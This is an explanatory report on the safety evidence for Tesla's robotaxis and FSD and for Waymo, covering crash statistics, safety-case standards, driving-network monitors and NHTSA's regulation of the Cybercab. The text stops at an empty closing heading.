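In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes that it had previously hidden. Electrek, which has often criticised the company, concluded that most were not the software's fault. In many, a human driver had run into the back or side of the Tesla. The average speed in the 17 crashes was 5.9 mph, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026).

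The next reports looked even better. In June, Electrek found one new incident, in which another driver hit a stopped robotaxi from behind. Alvarez found two in the reports for mid-June to mid-July. In Austin, a car changing lanes struck a Tesla waiting at a red light, and in Dallas, a neighbouring vehicle backed into a Tesla parked in an alley.

How much this shows about safety depends on how many cars were running. Electrek argued in June that the fleet was too small to have crashes. RobotaxiTracker had recorded only 31 Tesla robotaxis on the road in the previous week, 14 of them without a safety monitor. In August, Alvarez used the same website to count 196 Teslas in six cities. The fleet had probably grown, but the August figure seems to include every car on the website's list, even those that had not driven recently. In October, NHTSA put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000 but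 did not say how many carried passengers.

Suppose 14 cars each drove 150 miles a day. Together they would cover 63,000 miles in a 30-day month. If they crashed once every 83,000 miles on average, almost half of all months would still have no crashes, so a single month without a crash is very weak evidence that such a fleet is safe.

Crashes became more frequent after the quiet period. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, up from three a month from May to July. That made 24 crashes without a safety monitor on board and 43 in all since July 2025. One of the September crashes led to hospital treatment and may well be the pothole crash in Dallas.

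Motorhead estimates that the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. This gives one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000. That range overlaps widely with the range for the first 14 crashes, so the data do not show whether the crash rate has risen or fallen since the monitors left.

Motorhead argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven, but that depends on which mileage estimate is used. Electrek's estimate of 380,000 driverless miles by August would mean that the cars improved, from about one crash per 42,000 miles up to the end of July to one per 107,000 in the following two months. The two estimates may not cover the same cars. Requiring Tesla to report its mileage would settle the dispute.

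Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. In four of these, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. A crash caused by a remote driver is weak evidence of how well the software drives, although it shows that the software needed help.

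The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with injuries both happened in faster tests with a driver at the controls. A crash rate cannot be calculated from these figures without the mileage.

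### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla's supervised system has driven thousands of times farther than its driverless cars, so chance affects its crash rate much less. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. In November the company changed its method and claimed seven times fewer major collisions. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the figures in May 2026, and ten called the claims misleading marketing.

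Their main objection is that Tesla compares different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner. For the national average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also record which crashes set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used only those crashes for both sides, Tesla's advantage fell from about ten times to about three. The same correction would reduce Tesla's newer claim of seven times to a little over two.

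Tesla's page says the company chose this database because, of three federal databases, it considers this the one whose crashes are closest in severity to its own major collisions. That reason does not explain why Tesla includes the crashes without airbags.

The average Tesla is also newer, at 4.1 years old, than the average American vehicle, at 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which prevent crashes whether or not the car can drive itself. According to Tesla, its early cars without such features had 2.3 times as many major collisions per mile in 2025 as its newer ones when humans were driving. Some of that difference may be due to the drivers or to where they live.

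Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the last five seconds before impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving, which makes FSD look better and human drivers look worse. A 30-second window has the opposite fault, because it includes crashes that a driver caused well after taking control. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing its crash figures for both windows.

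The senators repeat these objections and add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Tesla acknowledges that damage or a poor mobile connection can keep it from recording a crash. But this applies equally to manually driven Teslas, so it affects the comparison with the national average more than a comparison between Teslas. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman reviewed the November 2025 report and concluded that none of its headline claims withstood scrutiny.

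### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

The best evidence Tesla has published compares cars using FSD with Teslas that people drove by hand, rather than with the national average. It appears in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, and covers North America from January to October 2025. Both groups have active safety features such as emergency braking, and Tesla records their crashes in the same way. The Dutch vehicle authority helped check the data. The table shows major collisions.

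| Type of road | Collisions with FSD | Miles with FSD (millions) | FSD, per million miles | By hand, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Main city street | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

These figures give one major collision per 5.0 million miles with FSD and one per 2.0 million with human drivers, or 61% fewer per mile with FSD. But FSD covered 63% of its miles on highways, where crashes are rare, compared with 46% for human drivers. At human drivers' collision rates for each type of road, the FSD miles would have led to about 753 collisions. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer.

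The overall distance between major collisions can also change when the software does not. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the rates in the table, that shift alone would reduce the distance from about 5.1 million to 4.7 million miles. A drop of this size would therefore not show that FSD had become more dangerous.

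FSD may not be the cause of the halving in major collisions, because drivers choose when to use it, and studies of other driver-assistance systems have found that people avoid them in complicated traffic. Suppose that 90% of the miles on city streets are easy, with 0.4 collisions per million miles, and 10% are hard, with 4. A person who drives all of them would have 0.76 collisions per million miles, which is the actual figure for main city streets. A system exactly as safe as that person, but used only on the easy miles, would have 0.4, so it would appear to prevent nearly half of all collisions even though it prevented none.

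Nobody knows whether the real difference between easy and hard miles is that large. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It also tells readers not to treat the results as causal estimates, but its advertising does not include that warning.

The comparison is also between a person driving alone and a person supervising FSD. The supervising driver prevented some crashes, as in the last-second takeovers that Tesla's former labellers described. The comparison is a fair way to judge a supervised product, but it does not measure how often the same software would crash with nobody at the wheel.

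Tesla's newer figures are similar. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By July it was reporting one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles driven manually, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Minor collisions occurred once per 1.6 million miles with FSD and once per 717,000 miles driven manually. None of these figures are adjusted for road type.

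### Waymo's matched comparison

Waymo can avoid two of these problems because its cars have no driver. Nobody decides to switch the system off before a difficult junction, and no supervisor in the car prevents crashes. The company also chooses its baseline more carefully. Reuters reports that Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use, and counts the same kind of crash for both.

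The adjustment works by weighting. If a share wᵢ of Waymo's miles is in area i, and human drivers there have hᵢ crashes per million miles, the baseline is

H = Σᵢ wᵢ·hᵢ

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and one in its suburbs, and drive 30% of their miles in the centre. Their citywide average is then 1.9. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles in the centre, its baseline should be 3.4, and comparing Waymo with the citywide average would be unfair to it.

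Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of this kind in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human baseline. The largest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where there were 96% fewer crashes with any injury. Gioino cites a later Waymo count, covering 127 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The estimates for serious injuries are less certain because such crashes are rare.

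Human crash data are incomplete, so the baseline involves some guesswork. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo's researchers increase the human count of injury crashes to allow for this. If they had divided the reported number by 0.68 and it turned out that no crashes had gone unreported, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%, so Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

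Other limits are harder to quantify. Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so the objection about age applies to them too. They drive some of their miles empty, with fewer people on board to be hurt. The human baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober person would do better than that baseline. Waymo's staff also did much of the research, though outside researchers collaborated and the company publishes far more of its data than Tesla does. These points could reduce the advantage, but they seem unlikely to eliminate an 80% difference.

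### How many miles without a death

Neither company's driverless record yet shows that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

The rule of three gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So if a fleet has had no deaths in n miles, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n.

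Americans have about 1.33 road deaths per 100 million miles, according to Kothari (2024), in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*. Setting 3/n equal to this rate gives

n = 3/(1.33 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 226 million miles

The rate has fallen somewhat since, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the required distance would rise from 226 million to 250 million miles. Tesla's driverless cars had covered less than 1% of either distance by September 2026. A single death, whoever caused it, would raise the 226 million miles to about 357 million.

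Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because its chance of covering 226 million miles without a death would be e^(−1.5), or 22%. Researchers therefore rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to measure, and have to assume that deaths fall along with them.

The rule of three also applies to Tesla's figures from Europe. EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that between April and July 2026, cars using FSD drove 41.9 million kilometres on highways in five countries without a major collision, while Teslas driven by hand had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. Tesla claims that FSD is 8.5 times safer on these roads. At the human rate, one would expect 8.6 collisions over the FSD distance, so Tesla seems to have counted zero collisions as one. By the rule of three, the data support a collision rate at least 2.9 times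 lower than that of human drivers. This is still a good result, though drivers again chose when to use the system.

There is no public count of deaths for supervised driving in general. At the average American rate, the 8.2 billion miles that FSD had driven by February 2026 would have led to about 109 deaths. Tesla's federal reports include fatal crashes, but the software version is hidden, so the public cannot tell FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. Tesla still says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Reuters notes that this would require replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla that is at least seven times safer.

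### Sensors and the gap between the companies

Waymo has much better evidence of safety than Tesla, but that evidence does not isolate the effect of its lidar and radar. Both companies operate in Austin, where Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles by September 2025. Comparing the same kinds of crash on the same streets there would remove the differences in traffic and reporting, but the companies' maps and software would still differ.

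Individual crashes are more informative. When another driver backed into a Tesla in an alley, no sensor on the Tesla would have prevented the crash. A remote employee's driving error is also not a failure of the car's perception. Lidar might have prevented the crash in which a robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 mph, if the cameras missed the object, but confirming that they did would require the car's internal data.

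Even if one company ran two fleets that differed only in their sensors, measuring the effect on crashes would take a great deal of driving. Suppose that adding radar and lidar prevents a fifth of reportable crashes, and that cars without them have one every 83,000 miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each fleet would have to drive about 29 million miles, over which the camera-only fleet would have about 350 crashes. Tesla's driverless cars have covered less than a tenth of that distance. Measuring the effect on serious injuries would take many times more than 29 million miles.

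## Building a safety case for a learned driver

Tesla's driverless cars have not driven far enough for crash records to show how safe they are, so the case for running them must rest partly on other evidence. Engineers in aviation, railways and healthcare face the same problem with new equipment. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

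### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians", and divides it into narrower, testable claims. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and driving records. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence supports the claim. If a car has stopped 500 times for a dummy on a test track, the argument must include reasons to expect it to stop for a child on a wet street.

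*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Warwick and Wayve, uses a newer form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. It adds defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, such as "all the dummies wore dark clothes". The developer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This discourages developers from collecting only favourable evidence. Chen and colleagues note that some developers write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

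### What the main standards ask

Four standards matter most for a learned driver.

| Standard | Current edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Hazards caused by faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise although nothing is faulty |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in vehicles, mainly machine learning |

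ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable. It requires developers to identify hazards, set safety goals, and control both hardware failures and software errors. It does not cover how well a system performs when everything works. The draft of the next edition, which includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to a 12-week ballot in October 2026.

A camera dazzled by the sun is not faulty, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Under the standard, a low sun is a triggering condition because it exposes a weakness in the design. Developers have to look for such conditions, assess the risk from known and unknown scenarios, and keep looking for hazards after release. The standard covers automation from Level 1 to Level 5, foreseeable misuse, and remote operation.

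UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, lists topics that a safety case must address. The standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and calls for developers to add hazards that its lists omit.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers training data, testing, retraining and monitoring in use. It states that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. The developer therefore has to build a safety argument for each project. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the document.

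None of the four prescribes a type of sensor. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) calls UL 4600 technology-neutral, and the ISO documents set out which risks developers should examine. A camera-only car can in principle satisfy all four, but its developer has to show that the risk from dazzled cameras is acceptable.

### One claim in detail: a pedestrian in low sun

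The claim "the car stops for a pedestrian in low sun" is too vague to test. A testable version is "on dry city streets, at up to 50 km/h and with the sun low ahead, the car stops for any pedestrian who is in its path at least 21 metres away." The distance is set at 21 metres because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about that far to stop from 50 km/h. The table divides the testable claim into four parts.

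| Part | What must be true | Useful evidence | Difficulty with cameras alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software detects the pedestrian at 21 metres or more | Track tests with dummies, and real recordings with distances measured by lidar | Saturated pixels contain no trace of the pedestrian |
| Recognition of degraded vision | If the car cannot see 21 metres ahead, it recognises this in time | Tests that compare the range the software thinks it has with the true range | The dazzled cameras have to judge their own view |
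| Fallback manoeuvre | The car slows to a speed that suits its view, or stops safely | Track tests of slowing down, including with traffic behind | Frequent slowing may lead to rear-end collisions |
| Monitoring after release | The company learns of failures and corrects them | Records of crashes, near misses and takeovers | A missed pedestrian may leave no record |

Detection is the easiest part to test, but it needs many tests. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such tests. The tests must also vary in clothing, street, sun angle and dirt on the windscreen, because 300 runs with the same dummy on one afternoon are closer to a single test.

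The fallback depends on how far the cameras can still detect objects. If glare cuts that range to 15 metres, the car has to slow to about 41 km/h. Engineers can verify on a track that it slows down, and the brakes fall under ISO 26262. A company can also exclude the streets with the worst glare at sunset from the operational design domain.

Recognising degraded vision is the hardest part of the safety case to support with cameras alone. Glare that hides a pedestrian can also mislead the software that judges visibility, a common-cause failure. Suppose the software recognises 99% of all glare but only half of the cases in which glare hides a person. The safety case depends on the second figure, which the developer can measure only by finding many cases in which the pedestrian detector failed. Radar or lidar would help, because a solid echo where the camera system detects only empty road is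 an independent sign that something is wrong.

One remedy is for the car to use its position, its direction and the time to calculate when the sun will be low ahead, and to slow down in advance. This doesn't require a camera image, but the car would sometimes slow down needlessly, for example when a building blocks the sun, and the method doesn't help with fog or dust.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a camera-only car that passes close to a pedestrian it didn't detect may record an uneventful drive. A car that also has lidar can store every case in which lidar detected a person and the cameras did not. The developer of a camera-only car can instead search later images for people who should have been detected earlier, study drivers' takeovers, or run some test cars with lidar.

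### What end-to-end learning changes

Engineers can give a separate perception component its own requirement, such as "detect a pedestrian 21 metres away in 99.99% of cases", but an end-to-end network may have no such component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for Level 3 systems. If one network does nearly all the driving, its target is almost the same as the target for the whole car, and proving that the network meets it still requires an enormous number of miles.

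Retraining can also change behaviour the developer did not mean to change, and engineers can't read the reasons for a decision from the network's internal numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that standards alone cannot justify such a system, because no validated standards for it exist yet. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for these systems still consists mainly of benchmark scores rather than guarantees.

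### Whether readable outputs explain the driving

Readable outputs, such as pedestrian positions or an explanation in words, can support the pedestrian claim only if the network uses that information to drive.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that write a reason before they output a path then follow that reason. When NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because a car that moves right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up further left. But AutoVLA also followed its stated direction 89% of the time on the recordings used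 for Alpamayo, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

A model's description may not determine how it drives, even if the description is accurate. Researchers replaced AutoVLA's stated decision with a different one and let it continue. On one dataset, its path moved only about 0.2 metres more than after a harmless rewording, compared with 2.4 metres when they blanked out the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly reports that driving models produced nearly identical paths when given contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration.

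Training can make a model's written explanations match its driving more closely. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a method that rewarded consistency produced the most faithful explanations of the methods compared, but the predicted paths became about 5% less accurate. A safety case can use written explanations to find faults, but they are currently poor proof of why a car braked.

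### Monitors and rule-based limits

An independent monitor can warn of some failures without having to explain how the driving network works. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to read the internal values of three driving networks and predict collisions and other serious failures within two seconds. In simulation, with false alarms in 5% of ordinary moments, it warned before 50% to 73% of failures. The average warning time was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero.

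These figures are somewhat too favourable because the researchers chose the alarm threshold using the test routes. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the monitor caught 44% of failures for one of the networks, and a simpler method that checks whether successive plans agree caught 60%. False alarms 5% of the time add up to three minutes an hour. One second is long enough for a car to slow by 25 km/h, but too short to rely on a person to react.

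Rule-based limits reject a dangerous plan whatever the network's reasons for it. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye's researchers published in 2017. It sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The rule assumes that the car behind accelerates at rate a during the reaction time and then brakes at rate b, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate B. If both drive at 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 40 metres.

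*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested such checks in simulation on SparseDriveV2, a camera-only driving network. Rules that rejected dangerous paths reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63% to 60% because the car's only alternative was often to brake. Adding corrections to the detected scene and a planner for recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83%, but collisions rose again to 0.145 per route. This full version also used lidar and a vision-language model that took seconds to choose a recovery. When the simulator supplied the true positions of everything around the car, success reached 90%, so perception errors still limited the result.

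A rule about distance cannot protect a pedestrian whom the system has not detected. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a design with the same problem, developed by NVIDIA with Mercedes-Benz, in which a rule-based driver runs beside the learned one and takes over when an evaluator finds that confidence has dropped. In low sun, this helps only if confidence drops and the rule-based driver can still perceive the road.

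### Whether an update makes the car worse

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how updates can damage a driving network. They retrained two planning networks on new recordings of seven kinds of scenario, one kind after another, and tested them in closed-loop simulation. None of the 24 updated versions was measurably better than the version it replaced. The table shows some results on 56 test scenarios. A network passed a scenario if it made enough progress, caused no collision, stayed on the road and drove in the right direction.

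| Network and update | Passed before | Newly failed | Newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, whole network retrained | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, small added layers trained, with old examples | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added layers trained | 48 | 28 | 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, same, with old examples | 48 | 1 | 2 |

Repeating examples from earlier stages of training prevented most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. The study exaggerates the usual risk, because a company would normally train on a mix of all kinds of scenario, and doing so recovered much of the loss. The networks also received the positions of objects, not images. The choice of test still matters for any developer. Half of the 12 updated PlanTF versions matched recorded human paths more closely than before, but all 12 scored worse in closed-loop driving.

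For the pedestrian claim, the regression tests that developers rerun after every update should include each known failure in low sun and variations of it, so that the network can't pass by learning one clip. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) automates this step by extracting the cause of a failure and generating new scenarios that preserve it. It also checks that each new failure has the same cause, since a car can hit the same pedestrian for a different reason. Generated video can supply such scenarios if it reproduces glare realistically.

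A staged release then limits the harm from anything the tests missed. The company can first run the new software in shadow mode, where it makes decisions without controlling the car, and then give it to a small group of customers, as Tesla did with version 15. This finds common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. If 10,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 2.1 million miles in a week. At the rate Tesla reports for FSD, about one major collision per 5 million miles, they would average 0.4 major collisions that week. A version twice as dangerous would average 0.8, and a week of data would be too little to detect the difference.

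### The supervisor as a safety component

In a supervised car, the driver is part of the safety system. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that the safety case must therefore cover driver monitoring, the design of the displays, and how well people intervene. If the software makes f dangerous errors per mile and the driver fails to correct a share m of them, the crash rate is

R = f·m

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 2,000 miles and the driver misses 1 in 1,000. The car then crashes once every 2 million miles. If better software makes such an error only every 50,000 miles but the driver misses 1 in 40, the crash rate is the same. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to intervene about every eight weeks with the first version but less than once every three years with the second, and few people stay alert for an event that rare.

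Experiments confirm that drivers pay less attention as they get used to automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people cars with driver assistance for a month. Ten of the cars could also keep themselves in the middle of the lane. Drivers using that function were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

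Drivers supervising an automated system can crash even while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. These drivers were looking at the object, so a camera that monitors the driver's eyes would have classed them as attentive, but they apparently expected the car to deal with it.

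A warning helps, but drivers still need time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between a takeover request and the driver's response. A car at 65 mph covers 78 metres in that time. Some drivers take much longer than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no urgency. These studies measure response times after an alert, but a supervising driver often has to notice the danger without one.

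### The supervised case and the driverless case

A supervised car can fail to detect the pedestrian and still satisfy the claim if the driver brakes. The developer then needs evidence that drivers notice such failures in low sun, after months of good performance and without an alert. Low sun dazzles drivers too, so they are not a fully independent safeguard, although a sun visor and a small head movement help. ISO 21448 mentions inattention at Level 2 as a hazard. UL 4600 excludes driver vigilance, so meeting it would leave this part of the supervised case unproven.

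The safety case for a driverless car needs no evidence that a driver is paying attention, but the car's software has to recognise every dangerous loss of vision and respond without human help. The safety case can rely on a smaller operational design domain, which a company can enforce more easily for its own fleet than for customers' cars. To use miles from supervised driving as evidence, the developer has to work out what the car would have done at each takeover if the driver had not intervened.

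Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they cannot take the driver's place in an emergency, because a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 21 metres ahead in a second and a half.

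## How United States authorities judge these systems

No federal agency has to approve a car before its maker sells it, so Tesla doesn't have to show federal regulators a safety case. The manufacturer itself certifies that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, tests a sample of cars, and investigates suspected problems. The states decide who may drive on their roads and whether a car may drive itself.

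No federal standard requires lidar or radar. The closest is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which has not yet taken effect. It requires cars to stop for vehicles and pedestrians in listed situations, some of them in the dark, but lets manufacturers choose the sensors. There is also no federal standard for how well a car must drive itself, although EVwire reports that NHTSA is developing one. For now, the agency's main power over camera-only driving is to treat dangerous behaviour as a defect.

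### From complaint to recall

A defect investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA collects complaints and crash reports and questions the company. The agency then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed questions and sometimes tests. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it asks for a recall, and companies nearly always agree. If one refuses, NHTSA can order the recall, but it may have to prove the defect in court.

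The agency must show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The law doesn't define unreasonable risk as a number of crashes per mile. Two appeals-court rulings against General Motors give the phrase much of its meaning. In 1975, in a case about truck wheels that broke, the court required a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. It also counted failures caused by misuse that the manufacturer could have expected. In 1977, in a case about a steering part, the court held that a risk can be unreasonable even if few people have been hurt.

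Both rulings matter for FSD. A driver who stops watching the road is misusing a supervised system, but Tesla can expect some drivers to do so. Evidence that cars using FSD crash less often than average would not settle whether FSD has a defect, because the legal test concerns a particular failure. For example, a car whose brakes fail on steep hills is defective even if it is very safe everywhere else.

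NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older system, has been through every stage. The agency opened an evaluation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles, and upgraded it in June 2022. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software meant to detect inattentive drivers sooner. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether this remedy was good enough, and Reuters listed that inquiry as still active in May 2026. The two main FSD investigations have not got as far. The one on poor visibility has reached engineering analysis, and the one on red lights and wrong lanes was still a preliminary evaluation in September, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

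Because Tesla can change its software remotely, it could correct a defect without declaring a recall. The cars would be safer, but owners and regulators might never learn about the defect. In its July 2026 letter about visibility, NHTSA therefore told Tesla to state whether it intends to file a recall for each relevant change and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

### The Cybercab's missing brake pedal

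On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it. NHTSA's opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), notes that the cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 of them. Tesla had told the agency that the cars met all applicable standards, but it may have decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

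This kind of inquiry, called an audit query, differs from a defect investigation because NHTSA doesn't need to prove an unreasonable risk if a car fails a standard. The manufacturer can still ask to be excused from a recall by arguing that the failure has no consequence for safety.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the Cybercab, which Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes. The agency asks whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it. If it did, Tesla must explain why removing them does not break the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla must also provide any evidence that the car fails a standard, even from tests it considers invalid. A responsible Tesla officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate.

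Tesla's hardest question is probably about the brakes. The federal brake standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has none. Google raised the same problem in 2016, when it was planning a car without pedals. NHTSA was willing to treat the software as the car's driver for some purposes, but told Google that it could not remove the foot control requirement by reinterpreting the standard. Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

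Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Tesla's legal argument therefore remains unknown, although it seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

The inquiry has almost nothing to do with cameras. Zoox needed special permission for its robotaxi, which has lidar and radar but no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors.

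### Exemptions and changes to the rules

A manufacturer whose design can't meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption. Zoox received one in August 2026 for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, as Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports. That is the legal maximum, since each manufacturer is limited to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. The exemption lets Zoox turn its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles into a paid service.

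That limit of 2,500 cars a year explains why Tesla prefers to certify the Cybercab itself. Musk wants to build the car by the million, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), and a million cars would take 400 years at that rate. In April, Tesla was also planning a fallback version with a steering wheel and pedals, which should be easier to register and deploy, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

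NHTSA is rewriting the rules that hinder the Cybercab. It counts eight such projects, including changes to the standards on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The brake proposal would drop the requirement for a hand or foot control in vehicles not meant for human drivers, but these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. None of the changes the agency names would add a sensor requirement.

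Until NHTSA finishes this work, the existing standards remain in force. A car generally has to meet the standards that applied when it was built, so a new brake rule would help future Cybercabs more than those already in Austin. If Tesla used temporary controls, that might raise doubts about whether the car was designed never to be driven by a person.

Congress could change more than NHTSA can. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would raise the limit on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year and require developers of driverless systems to prepare a safety case. In August the industry's association, which represents Waymo and Zoox, was still urging lawmakers to create a federal framework, according to CBT News.

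### Three videos of speeding robotaxis

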